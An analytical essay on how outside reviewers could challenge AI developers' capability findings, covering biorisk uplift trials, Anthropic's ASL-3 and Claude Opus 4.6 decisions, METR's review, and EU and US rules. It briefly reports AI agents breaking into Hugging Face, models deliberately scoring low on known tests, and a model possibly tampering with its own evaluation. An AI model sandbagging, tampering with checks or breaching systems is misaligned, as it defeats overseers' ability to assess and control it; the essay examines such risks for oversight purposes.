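Some critics think this rule depends on a number nobody has. The newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Planned Obsolescence expresses far more worry about extinction but some sympathy with this argument, and guesses that looser scientific standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI rules. Anthropic admits in a footnote to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that its staff debate whether anyone can meaningfully estimate the size of the biological risk.

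The objection is weaker for a capability than for extinction, because experimenters can give people a model and count how many succeed at a task. An official also has to decide whether a developer may release a model without safeguards. An official who allows it is treating p as below the threshold, even if nobody writes the number down.

The official often doesn't need a precise figure either. If competent reviewers' estimates range from 5 to 40 per cent, or from 0.1 to 1 per cent, they all fall on the same side of 2 per cent and the disagreement makes no difference. The burden of proof matters when the estimates fall on both sides of 2 per cent, say from 0.5 to 10 per cent. Putting the burden on the developer is then reasonable, because the developer can keep the safeguards on while it pays for a better test.

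The rule fails when L is enormous. If the loss is a million times the cost, the threshold is 0.0001 per cent, and no experiment or panel could tell whether p is above or below that. The argument is then about how much to sacrifice for protection against remote catastrophes, and writing down a number would give it false precision.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic faced a decision of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy had a capability threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached the threshold needed stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company also had to apply them to a model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold,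 so inconclusive evidence was enough to require them.

The evidence from a trial by Anthropic was inconclusive. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. All of them made critical mistakes. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

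The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the capability out. The small groups in the trial justify much of this caution, although it looks double-counted because the company had already chosen conservative limits. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points either way on the control group's score. If that group's true average were 12 per cent, the ratio would be about 5.3, and if it were 38 per cent, about 1.7, so the trial could not reliably distinguish an acceptable model from an alarming one. In other tests, biosecurity specialists thought the model substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, fewer than the 27 set as the level for concern.

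Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections without having determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them, and said it might remove them later, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It also wanted practice in running them before a model clearly needed them, which made the precaution less wasteful if it proved unnecessary. The protections required extra computing, and the new filters would wrongly block some legitimate requests.

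This was close to good practice. Most of the caution was in the policy, and the company published the ambiguous score instead of inflating it. But it did not publish figures for p, C or L with the decision, so outsiders could not judge whether its threshold was sensible.

### Evidence on paper and at the bench

Sceptics had already objected to this type of evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) urged policymakers to develop precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm, and well-controlled experiments, first, instead of mandating tests that lacked rigour. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at eight companies' tests and found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests mostly did not measure hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg also noted that five times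 the control group's 25 per cent would be 125 per cent, and that Anthropic had not said whether its scale went that high.

Even so, they thought the safeguards were largely justified, because the same weak tests could not rule out the danger. These two conclusions are compatible, since weak evidence may leave p far below 50 per cent but still above 2 per cent. SecureBio, which writes some of these tests, replies to the sceptics in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that laboratory trials would be the best evidence, but written tests still provide some.

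In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and found no sign that Claude helped, although everyone did surprisingly well. Much larger studies appeared in 2026. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 novices who worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers work done entirely on computers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon set its criteria for a material benefit in advance.

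| Trial | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Plan on paper how to acquire a biological weapon | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work that models making a virus | 5.2 per cent finished the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
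| Gupta and colleagues | Written attack plans for four kinds of weapon | Confirmed material benefit for radiological weapons only |

The laboratory trial bears most directly on the ASL-3 decision, because its participants could use Claude Opus 4 without the filters. The sceptics can fairly quote its main result, but only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

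Anthropic's policy did not put a number on "significantly", so the trial's implications for the threshold depend on how large an increase in success counts as significant help. The trial comes close to excluding a tenfold increase for novices using mid-2025 models, but a doubling is still possible.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes that AI mainly helps with digital work and that physical skill remains a substantial barrier. It also cites an analysis arguing that trials like these understate the risk because people exaggerate the importance of unwritten skills. The post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* raises a different objection, that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. A laboratory trial with trained biologists would test that objection directly.

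Sceptics can also ask for too much evidence. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when newer models were already available. A later METR trial broke down, according to Planned Obsolescence, because programmers left or switched tasks for fear of having to do their normal work without AI. Even if sceptics were sincere in asking for a conclusive trial of each model, a regulator that had to wait for one could never require safeguards in time.

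Anthropic's assessments have since become more alarming. In 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known biological or chemical weapons. It placed the model below the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The 2026 assessment does not show that the much weaker Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for known weapons a year earlier.

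### Which findings to challenge

By this formula, a regulator with few challengers should send them first to findings that a model is below a threshold, because mistakes there do more harm. If one in 20 of these findings is wrong and L is 50, correcting the errors avoids an average loss of 2.5 per finding. Even if half of alarming findings are wrong, correcting them avoids an average loss of only 0.5 per finding when C is 1. Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little.

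Reassuring findings can also be very weak. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices using the company's Beam model with novices using another model, Kimi K3, as they planned how to reconstruct a virus. The trial was small, had a large outlier and found no statistically significant difference. Reflection acknowledged this, yet concluded that neither model "offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A competent challenger would have quickly pointed out that a trial that small cannot show that an effect is absent, and that comparing two models with each other cannot show whether either is more useful than an internet search.

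But developers can also gain from alarming findings. A frightening result advertises a model's power, and it can justify rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic's filters cover the development of rival frontier models as well as biology and hacking. Some would call that a competitive move, though the reviewer thinks Anthropic's reasons are legitimate either way.

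C can also be large. If an alarming finding led a regulator to ban the open release of every similar model, C might be 20 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 2 per cent to 40 per cent. A finding strong enough to justify one company's filters could be far too weak to justify the ban. Challengers who only attack reassuring findings would never point this out.

So the regulator should assign most of its challengers to below-threshold findings, and also challenge any alarming finding that would restrict people other than the developer that made it. It should challenge a few of the other alarming findings at random, so that no developer can count on exaggerating unnoticed. Safeguards can stay on during a challenge. Under these rules, Anthropic could have introduced its ASL-3 protections without waiting for a challenge, because they were voluntary, reversible and applied only to its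 own model. Biologists would have had good grounds to request a challenge later if the filters kept blocking their harmless requests.

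## Connecting the review to a decision

A successful challenge to a capability finding changes little unless someone has to act on it or explain why not. The FDA can depart from its advisory committees' votes, and officials who receive an AI review could have the same freedom or much less. Under current laws and proposals, a review can lead to anything from a report that requires no action to an order that takes a model out of use.

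### Advice, answers, presumptions and vetoes

Suppose reviewers conclude that a model has reached a capability threshold, but its developer disagrees. If the reviewers only give advice, the regulator can ignore them without offering a reason. Neither side then gains much by putting effort into the review, and the developer may do better to lobby the official who decides. Lawsuits over the advice itself are unlikely, because the advice changes nobody's legal position.

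Officials find advice harder to ignore when they must answer it in writing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, can only make recommendations, but the Transportation Secretary must respond formally to those it receives within 90 days. A rule like this encourages the challenger to make specific points that are hard to dismiss, and the developer to supply rebuttals that the official can adopt. The written answer also gives a court something to examine. American judges can overturn an agency's decision if it ignored an important part of the problem, so an official who skips the reviewers' best argument takes a legal risk. Officials may protect themselves with long, empty replies, so the rule should require an answer to each of the reviewers' numbered points.

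A finding can also serve as a presumption, which stands until someone produces evidence to defeat it. In the example, the developer would have to keep stronger safeguards on until a new test showed that the model was below the threshold. Both sides would present their best evidence early, because an unfavorable finding would be hard to reverse. A presumption could also give developers a reason to cooperate, if the regulator accepted their findings without further proof when challengers found no serious error. The parties are likely to go to court over how much evidence is needed to rebut a presumption, so the regulator should name the required test and score in advance.

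Giving a panel the power to veto a release raises the stakes most. Each side would have reason to fight over every appointment, and the side that lost the decision could only sue. Panel members may also become too cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster but would seldom notice the benefits lost when they blocked a model. If the panel were private, a developer could argue that Congress had unlawfully given government power to private parties.

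Officials can also block a model without any review. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University describes a federal order that made Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. The government cited national security. Anthropic disputed the danger and complained that it had seen almost none of the evidence. Hadfield argued that the country had no neutral way to settle the dispute, whoever was right.

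Review findings can matter again if a model causes harm and someone sues. If a favourable review were a complete defence, developers would look for the most lenient reviewer. If it were only evidence of reasonable care, an injured person could still show what the reviewer had missed, and the developer would have reason to want a thorough review.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act gives a standing panel of scientists a formal role in enforcing its rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) sought 60 members with up-to-date technical or social expertise, who would serve as individuals and not as representatives of an employer. It announced the appointments, for renewable two-year terms, on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

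According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel has one to three experts from each EU country and each of the EU's close partners in the European Economic Area, and at least 80 per cent of members come from these countries. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that members may not work for or have a contract with an AI model provider during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public. The Commission may appoint a chair and vice-chair recommended by a simple majority of members.

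These independence rules are strict about current ties, but like the FDA's, they would need a cooling-off period to deal with rewards that members receive after their terms end. Country quotas also do little to ensure varied opinions. The University of Cambridge names five members who belong or used to belong to one of its research centres. This doesn't show bias, but the Commission would have to ask about members' views as well as their nationalities to avoid Team B's mistake.

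The panel's strongest power is to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 of the Act. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at European level or meets the criteria for "systemic risk", a classification that brings extra duties. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, including through fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

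The panel therefore needs only reasoned suspicion to raise an alert, while the Commission has to justify any restriction, which the provider can contest in the EU's courts. But Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to act on an alert. Requiring it to answer every alert in writing would take little work and would make it harder to quietly ignore an awkward one.

Nobody on the panel has the job of arguing against a developer's finding, although a member who drafts an alert comes close. The Commission can also appoint panel members to test the model, so the same scientist could press for an alert and later judge whether it was right. Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to end this mixing of advocate and judge. The Commission should choose testers from the members who had no part in the alert.

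### Disclosure laws in three states

American states have focused on making developers publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, the first such requirement in any state according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

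Under all three laws, the state must prove that a company broke a rule. The rules mainly concern what the company published, reported or promised, and an outsider's view that the model is dangerous does not stop its release. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework. If the framework sets a threshold too high, the developer can pass the audit with a model that most biologists would find alarming.

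### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published an earlier draft in June as the Great American AI Act. Their bill would require annual compliance audits of developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization".

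This verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Kantrowitz would not have let his scientist judges decide that policy question.

The verifier must report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer must then describe in writing, within 14 days, how it is carrying out the recommendations. Within another seven days, the verifier states whether those steps are enough. The bill itself does not require the developer to follow the recommendations, though later regulations might.

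If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can immediately suspend or restrict the model with a provisional order. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Courts can generally review only final orders and can overturn them only on limited grounds such as arbitrariness.

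The bill would therefore give a developer a hearing to contest a restriction, but it would give nobody a hearing to argue that the Secretary should have imposed one. A challenger who thought the verifier was too lenient could only write to the department. The bill would also make this procedure the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out informal orders on those grounds.

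The developer chooses and pays the verifier, which encourages leniency. But the Commerce Department must revoke the verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill specifies no matching penalty for false alarms, so a verifier could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, which is a form of worst-case drift. The department could discourage this by scoring verifiers on false alarms as well as missed problems.

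Trahan's office argued for the June draft on the grounds that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Hadfield, whose colleagues helped develop the idea, adds that good tests do not exist yet and that a market would attract the money to invent them. Khan replies in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that private assessors make sense when a government has too many assessments to do itself, and there are only about five frontier developers. Khan's argument is stronger for the next few years, because the market Hadfield wants would have very few customers, and each could choose its own examiner.

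HB9925 was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Democratic lawmaker wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

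### Proposals from companies and campaigners

OpenAI's framework of June 2026 would require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The evaluators could recommend changes but could not block the model. The developer would publish the evaluators' findings and its own response. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan observes that this would weaken the requirement most when the evaluators were busiest, and she suggests a limited extension instead.

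Eight days later Anthropic proposed something much stricter, a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. By October Anthropic was circulating a weaker draft bill in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the bill, which dealt with overriding state laws.

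If "imminent" means that an attack is about to happen, a government could almost never meet the standard with a capability finding, because a test score does not show what anyone is planning. The FRONTIER Act requires only that the risk be "present or impending". A court could read that to cover a dangerous ability that criminals can already use, even if nobody knows of a plot.

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that puts more of the burden on developers. Government staff would examine every covered developer from the start. If the staff and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or release would stop until they resolved the dispute. Separate emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and it would need substantial evidence of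 present or imminent severe harm.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

| Rule or proposal | Effect of an outside finding | Who has to prove the case |
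|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | An alert can lead to an investigation | The Commission, if it restricts a model |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No direct effect on release | The state, if it alleges a violation |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer must answer in writing | The Commerce Secretary, for an emergency order |
| OpenAI's framework | The developer must publish a response | Nobody, since the government cannot block release |
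| Anthropic's October draft | Possible evidence in court | The government |
| ARI's plan | A dispute over safeguards halts the model | The developer in that dispute, the government for an emergency order |
| White House accord | None announced | Nobody |

None of these texts, as published or reported, assigns anyone to argue against a developer's capability finding. The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest to amend, because it already has deadlines for a report, an answer and a reply. Congress could let a challenger file a risk case alongside the verifier's report and require the developer to answer both.

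### Reviews that keep up with releases

The reactor hearings and the final rule took almost two years. A company that releases a model every four months would release about six in that time, so a review that long would reach a verdict on a model few people still used. Regulators can save time in several ways, and each suits a different kind of risk.

A full review before release offers the most protection but causes the most delay. It makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can keep a copy. A review tied to public release misses a company's internal use of the model, which both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan would cover.

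An agency with standing reviewers, such as the EU panel or the American bill's verifiers, does not have to spend weeks finding, screening and briefing people. Standing reviewers can also follow a model through training and notice when a developer changes its tests. But they grow used to the company's staff and methods, so a regulator should bring in at least one new challenger for each major review.

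Much of the argument can take place before the model exists. A panel might spend three months agreeing that a biological test will use 100 problems, four attempts at each and a version of the model without refusals. When the model arrives, reviewers only have to run the test and check for departures from the plan, which might take two weeks. Neither side can then change the method to suit the score. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this. A verifier must submit its methods for approval before it gets a licence, and loses the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. However, developers may train models to do well on a known test, or badly if they want a low score. Reviewers should keep the problems secret and reserve the right to add a test for an ability nobody expected.

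Provisional approval lets a developer release a model while the review continues. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause $100 million of harm a month for a year, or $1.2 billion in total. If the review takes a month and the regulator then withdraws the dangerous models, the expected harm during the review is 0.05 × $100 million, or $5 million per model. Provisional approval is better if a month's delay would cost the developer and its customers more than $5 million. But if attackers could copy a dangerous model in the first month and cause the full harm later, the expected harm would be 0.05 × $1.2 billion, or $60 million per model, and waiting would be much easier to justify.

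This approach works only if someone reopens the question when new evidence appears. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have seven days to file a new report after deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The developer would have another seven days to answer. A better way of eliciting the model's abilities, discovered months after release, could therefore lead to a second review without a new law or panel.

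Every deadline also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers miss it. If developers submitted 30 models a year and reviewers could finish only 20, OpenAI's rule would let ten models go on sale without a completed review. If the regulator instead held every model until its review was complete, the backlog after a year would amount to six months of work. A sensible compromise is to allow release with the stronger safeguards on until the reviewers finish. The clock should stop whenever the developer is late with evidence, because otherwise companies could win approval by submitting it late.

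### Delay, capture and false reassurance

Developers will say that even a short review loses them sales and helps foreign rivals. Delay can also harm the public, for example by holding back a version that fixes a security flaw. These are good reasons to exempt small updates and urgent repairs, and to challenge only the findings on which a decision depends. The case for exempting a major release is weaker, because the developer has usually worked on it for months and could let challengers see early versions. A company that brings in reviewers two weeks before launch causes much of the delay itself.

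Capture is harder to prevent, because a panel whose findings have legal force is worth influencing. Khan warns that if developers help to write the measurements, they will shape what the law means in practice, even if officials sign the final version. ARI's plan would partly address this by having the developer choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government assign another, once enough competent verifiers exist. If the assigned verifiers found serious problems in six of 20 reviews and the chosen ones found them in only one of the same 20, officials would have reason to check whether the chosen verifiers were too lenient. The comparison would not reveal problems that both groups missed because they used the same weak test, so the government should also repeat some of the work with its own methods, as ARI proposes.

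A formal finding may also make people think a question is closed. Companies will advertise a favourable review, and officials with other problems may stop paying attention. The reviewers can reduce this risk by publishing any dissent and having each finding expire, perhaps after six months or when the developer substantially changes the model. But a verifier that approved a model may be slow to admit it was wrong. Outsiders should therefore be able to request a new review by submitting new evidence, and the regulator should have to accept or refuse in writing within a fixed time.

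## Worked example: reviewing a finding that an AI model is below a threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that the model could not yet do the job of a junior researcher at the company. It also rated the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research as very low. METR published its criticisms of that rating in May, before it reviewed Anthropic's August report. The published record is detailed enough to show where an assigned challenger and separate judges would have made a difference.

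### A finding that rested on 16 people

Anthropic tracks automated research because AI that greatly speeds up AI development could outpace the company's methods for assessing risk. Its policy at the time set a threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". For a model above the threshold, the policy required strong security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the danger that the model pursues goals nobody intended.

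Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model was below this threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One test asked the model to make machine-learning code run faster. In its system card, Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup represented about 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. It scored 0.613 on a set of small research projects, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The designer of that test had judged a score of 0.6 equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

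Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that each had either judged the model against an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about it on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

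Anthropic acknowledged in its system card that this evidence was weak, calling the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and describing the result as a grey zone. An internal team also had the job of criticising the findings before the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Zvi Mowshowitz responded "Yikes" to the survey in his article *Claude Opus 4.6*, although he agreed with the level of safeguards Anthropic chose.

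### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) rates each objection as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection would have made METR disagree with the report's main conclusion. METR made no critical objections, five significant ones and four minor ones. An updated version of the review drops two of these objections because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text.

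The lowest answer on the survey's main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents had to choose this answer whether they saw a 1 per cent chance or a 49 per cent chance, so the survey could not support a rating of "very low". METR rated this flaw significant and recommended adding an option below 1 per cent or letting people write any percentage.

One of the five people whom Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and the report counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below even and one had not answered. METR rated this miscount significant too.

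METR rated the follow-ups themselves a minor issue. It thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though it found no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it saw. But contacting only the people who gave alarming answers can skew a result even without pressure. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then answer yes on the form, three of them by mistake. Following up with all six corrects those three mistakes, but nobody contacts the person who answered no by mistake, so the final count is three instead of four.

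The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the next safety level up, and its opening described the survey as a main input on whether to rule that level out. The table containing the main question described abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this framing a minor issue. It also considered it minor that the Risk Report left out the word "modest". The survey covered only "modest" improvements to scaffolding, so the omission made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was.

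METR also doubted that staff could estimate these things well, because its own trials had made it sceptical of surveys about AI's effect on people's work. It most doubted their judgements of what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. The Risk Report adds that some of the respondents' experience was with versions of the model other than the final one.

The remaining significant objections were about the argument around the survey. Anthropic used AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, which assumes that a model will automate AI research before it automates, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument for it.

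Anthropic had also considered only full automation, although a model could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent on engineering, experiments and analysis and two on deciding what to study. If AI does the eight weeks of work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks. Research then moves about 3.6 times as fast, although people still choose its direction.

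### What 16 answers can show

METR listed the small sample as a minor flaw. Even if Anthropic had run the survey perfectly, 16 answers could establish little. Let p be the share of all such staff who would say yes. If the answers are independent, the chance that 16 people all say no is (1 − p)¹⁶, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 17 per cent. With no yeses among 16 answers, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is therefore about 17 per cent. Excluding the person who never directly answered leaves 15 answers and raises the bound to 18 per cent.

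The same method gives an upper bound of about 55 per cent for the original answers, in which five of the 16 respondents said yes. The survey was therefore reassuring mostly because of the follow-ups, which METR knew only from summaries. The answers were probably not fully independent, since the respondents work for the same company and may have discussed the model with each other.

All these figures describe opinion, not the model's ability. If every one of the 16 believed there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could soon do the job, all of them would have ticked "unlikely" and the survey would have recorded no yeses. If a survey of 200 people with the same options recorded no yeses, the upper bound on the share who would say yes would fall to 1.5 per cent, but each of the 200 could still think the chance was 40 per cent. If a regulator required safeguards whenever the probability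 of a dangerous ability exceeded 2 per cent, as in the earlier calculation, an answer of "unlikely", which covers every probability below 50 per cent, would be almost no help.

### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields, and because the model had been on sale for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky area of science.

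METR's own tests are the better of these two reasons. The absence of public reports is only weak evidence about what the model could do inside Anthropic, because companies that automate AI research have little incentive to announce it and outside users may lack a frontier developer's tools and computing power. This evidence also became available only after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so it could not have revealed a danger before the public had access to the model.

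The review started on 6 March, about a month after the release. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring the pace of research. The team could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

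METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, though it did neither. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have embarrassed Anthropic, but readers still would not have learned what METR had found.

METR used its access well. Its questions led to the discovery of the miscount because Anthropic answered them, but METR had to accept many of the answers without verifying them.

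### A risk case for Claude Opus 4.6

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommended that regulators review a risk case alongside every developer's safety case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial.'" They worried that a safety case can leave out an important danger and that its assessors may not notice. A competent outside group would write the risk case, and the two sides would then exchange several rounds of argument, partly in person. Clymer and colleagues also wanted regulators to fund outside experts so that at least as much effort went into the risk case as into the safety case.

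The idea came from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that he meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that authorities including the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the method. This is a good reason not to present risk cases as established practice, but a weaker reason not to try them for AI, because deciding not to replace safety cases with risk cases doesn't test what happens when a reviewer reads both.

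Clymer and colleagues break a claim that a model cannot cause harm into steps that a challenger can attack. Testers identify ways to cause harm and design safer "proxy tasks" that a model would have to manage before it could cause that harm. The developer then shows that the model fails those tasks even after training on them, and that it will keep failing for as long as people use it. Ideally the model also fails easier versions, which gives a margin of safety. Anthropic could not complete this argument because Claude Opus 4.6 had passed most of the proxy tasks, so it relied on the survey instead.

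A risk case could therefore claim that Anthropic had not shown that the model was very unlikely to meet the threshold, without having to claim that the model had crossed it. The outline below includes replies that Anthropic has published or could reasonably make.

1. The model passed most of the tests that Anthropic built to rule this ability out. *Reply:* Those tests use short, well-defined tasks. A researcher has to manage a week of ambiguous work and know what matters to the organisation, and staff reported that the model fell short on both. It also solved fewer than half of 45 hard software problems in a test meant for a lower threshold.

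2. Five of the 16 staff at first said that the model could do the job or soon would. *Reply:* Several of them contradicted themselves elsewhere on the form, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help.

3. Better tools could close the gap, since an experimental scaffold more than doubled the speedup on the coding test. *Reply:* That was the best result on one narrow task, and nothing shows that the scaffold would help with ambiguous work.

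4. Research could accelerate dangerously before full automation, and the median respondent thought the model had already doubled their productivity. *Reply:* Anthropic's best estimate was that AI progress had been fairly steady for a year. METR itself doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, and that applies to alarming estimates too.

5. Anthropic used the model to debug the software that tested it, so the model could have tampered with its own results. *Reply:* Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous goals, and a model that wanted to look weak would hardly have passed most of its tests.

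The last reply is convincing, and the reply about contradictory answers might be convincing if the judges could read the forms. The reply about ambiguous work is sensible, but it leaves Anthropic with no test that would support its finding if the model failed. The points about tools and acceleration are harder to answer. Anthropic admitted that the margin below the threshold was unclear and that it had low confidence in its measure of progress. The Risk Report also recommends an industry threshold that includes "dramatically" accelerating research and says that Anthropic's models do not meet it, but most of the analysis concerns full automation. A fair judge would probably find that the model was below AI R&D-4, but that the Risk Report had not justified the words "very low".

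### Do safety cases invite motivated reasoning?

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking, because they have to argue that a model is safe when they should be collecting evidence. He wanted companies to publish risk reports instead. Buhl and colleagues had argued nearly the opposite, that writing the reasoning down helps developers and outsiders find its faults.

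Feakins and colleagues joined the debate in March 2026 from safety engineering, the field that developed safety cases. They accept much of Greenblatt's criticism but blame the way AI researchers have used the method. In their view, a safety case should record decisions from the start of a system's development until its retirement. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because nobody has found a serious problem with it. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in a test. Engineers call a document written only to confirm a decision "paper safety".

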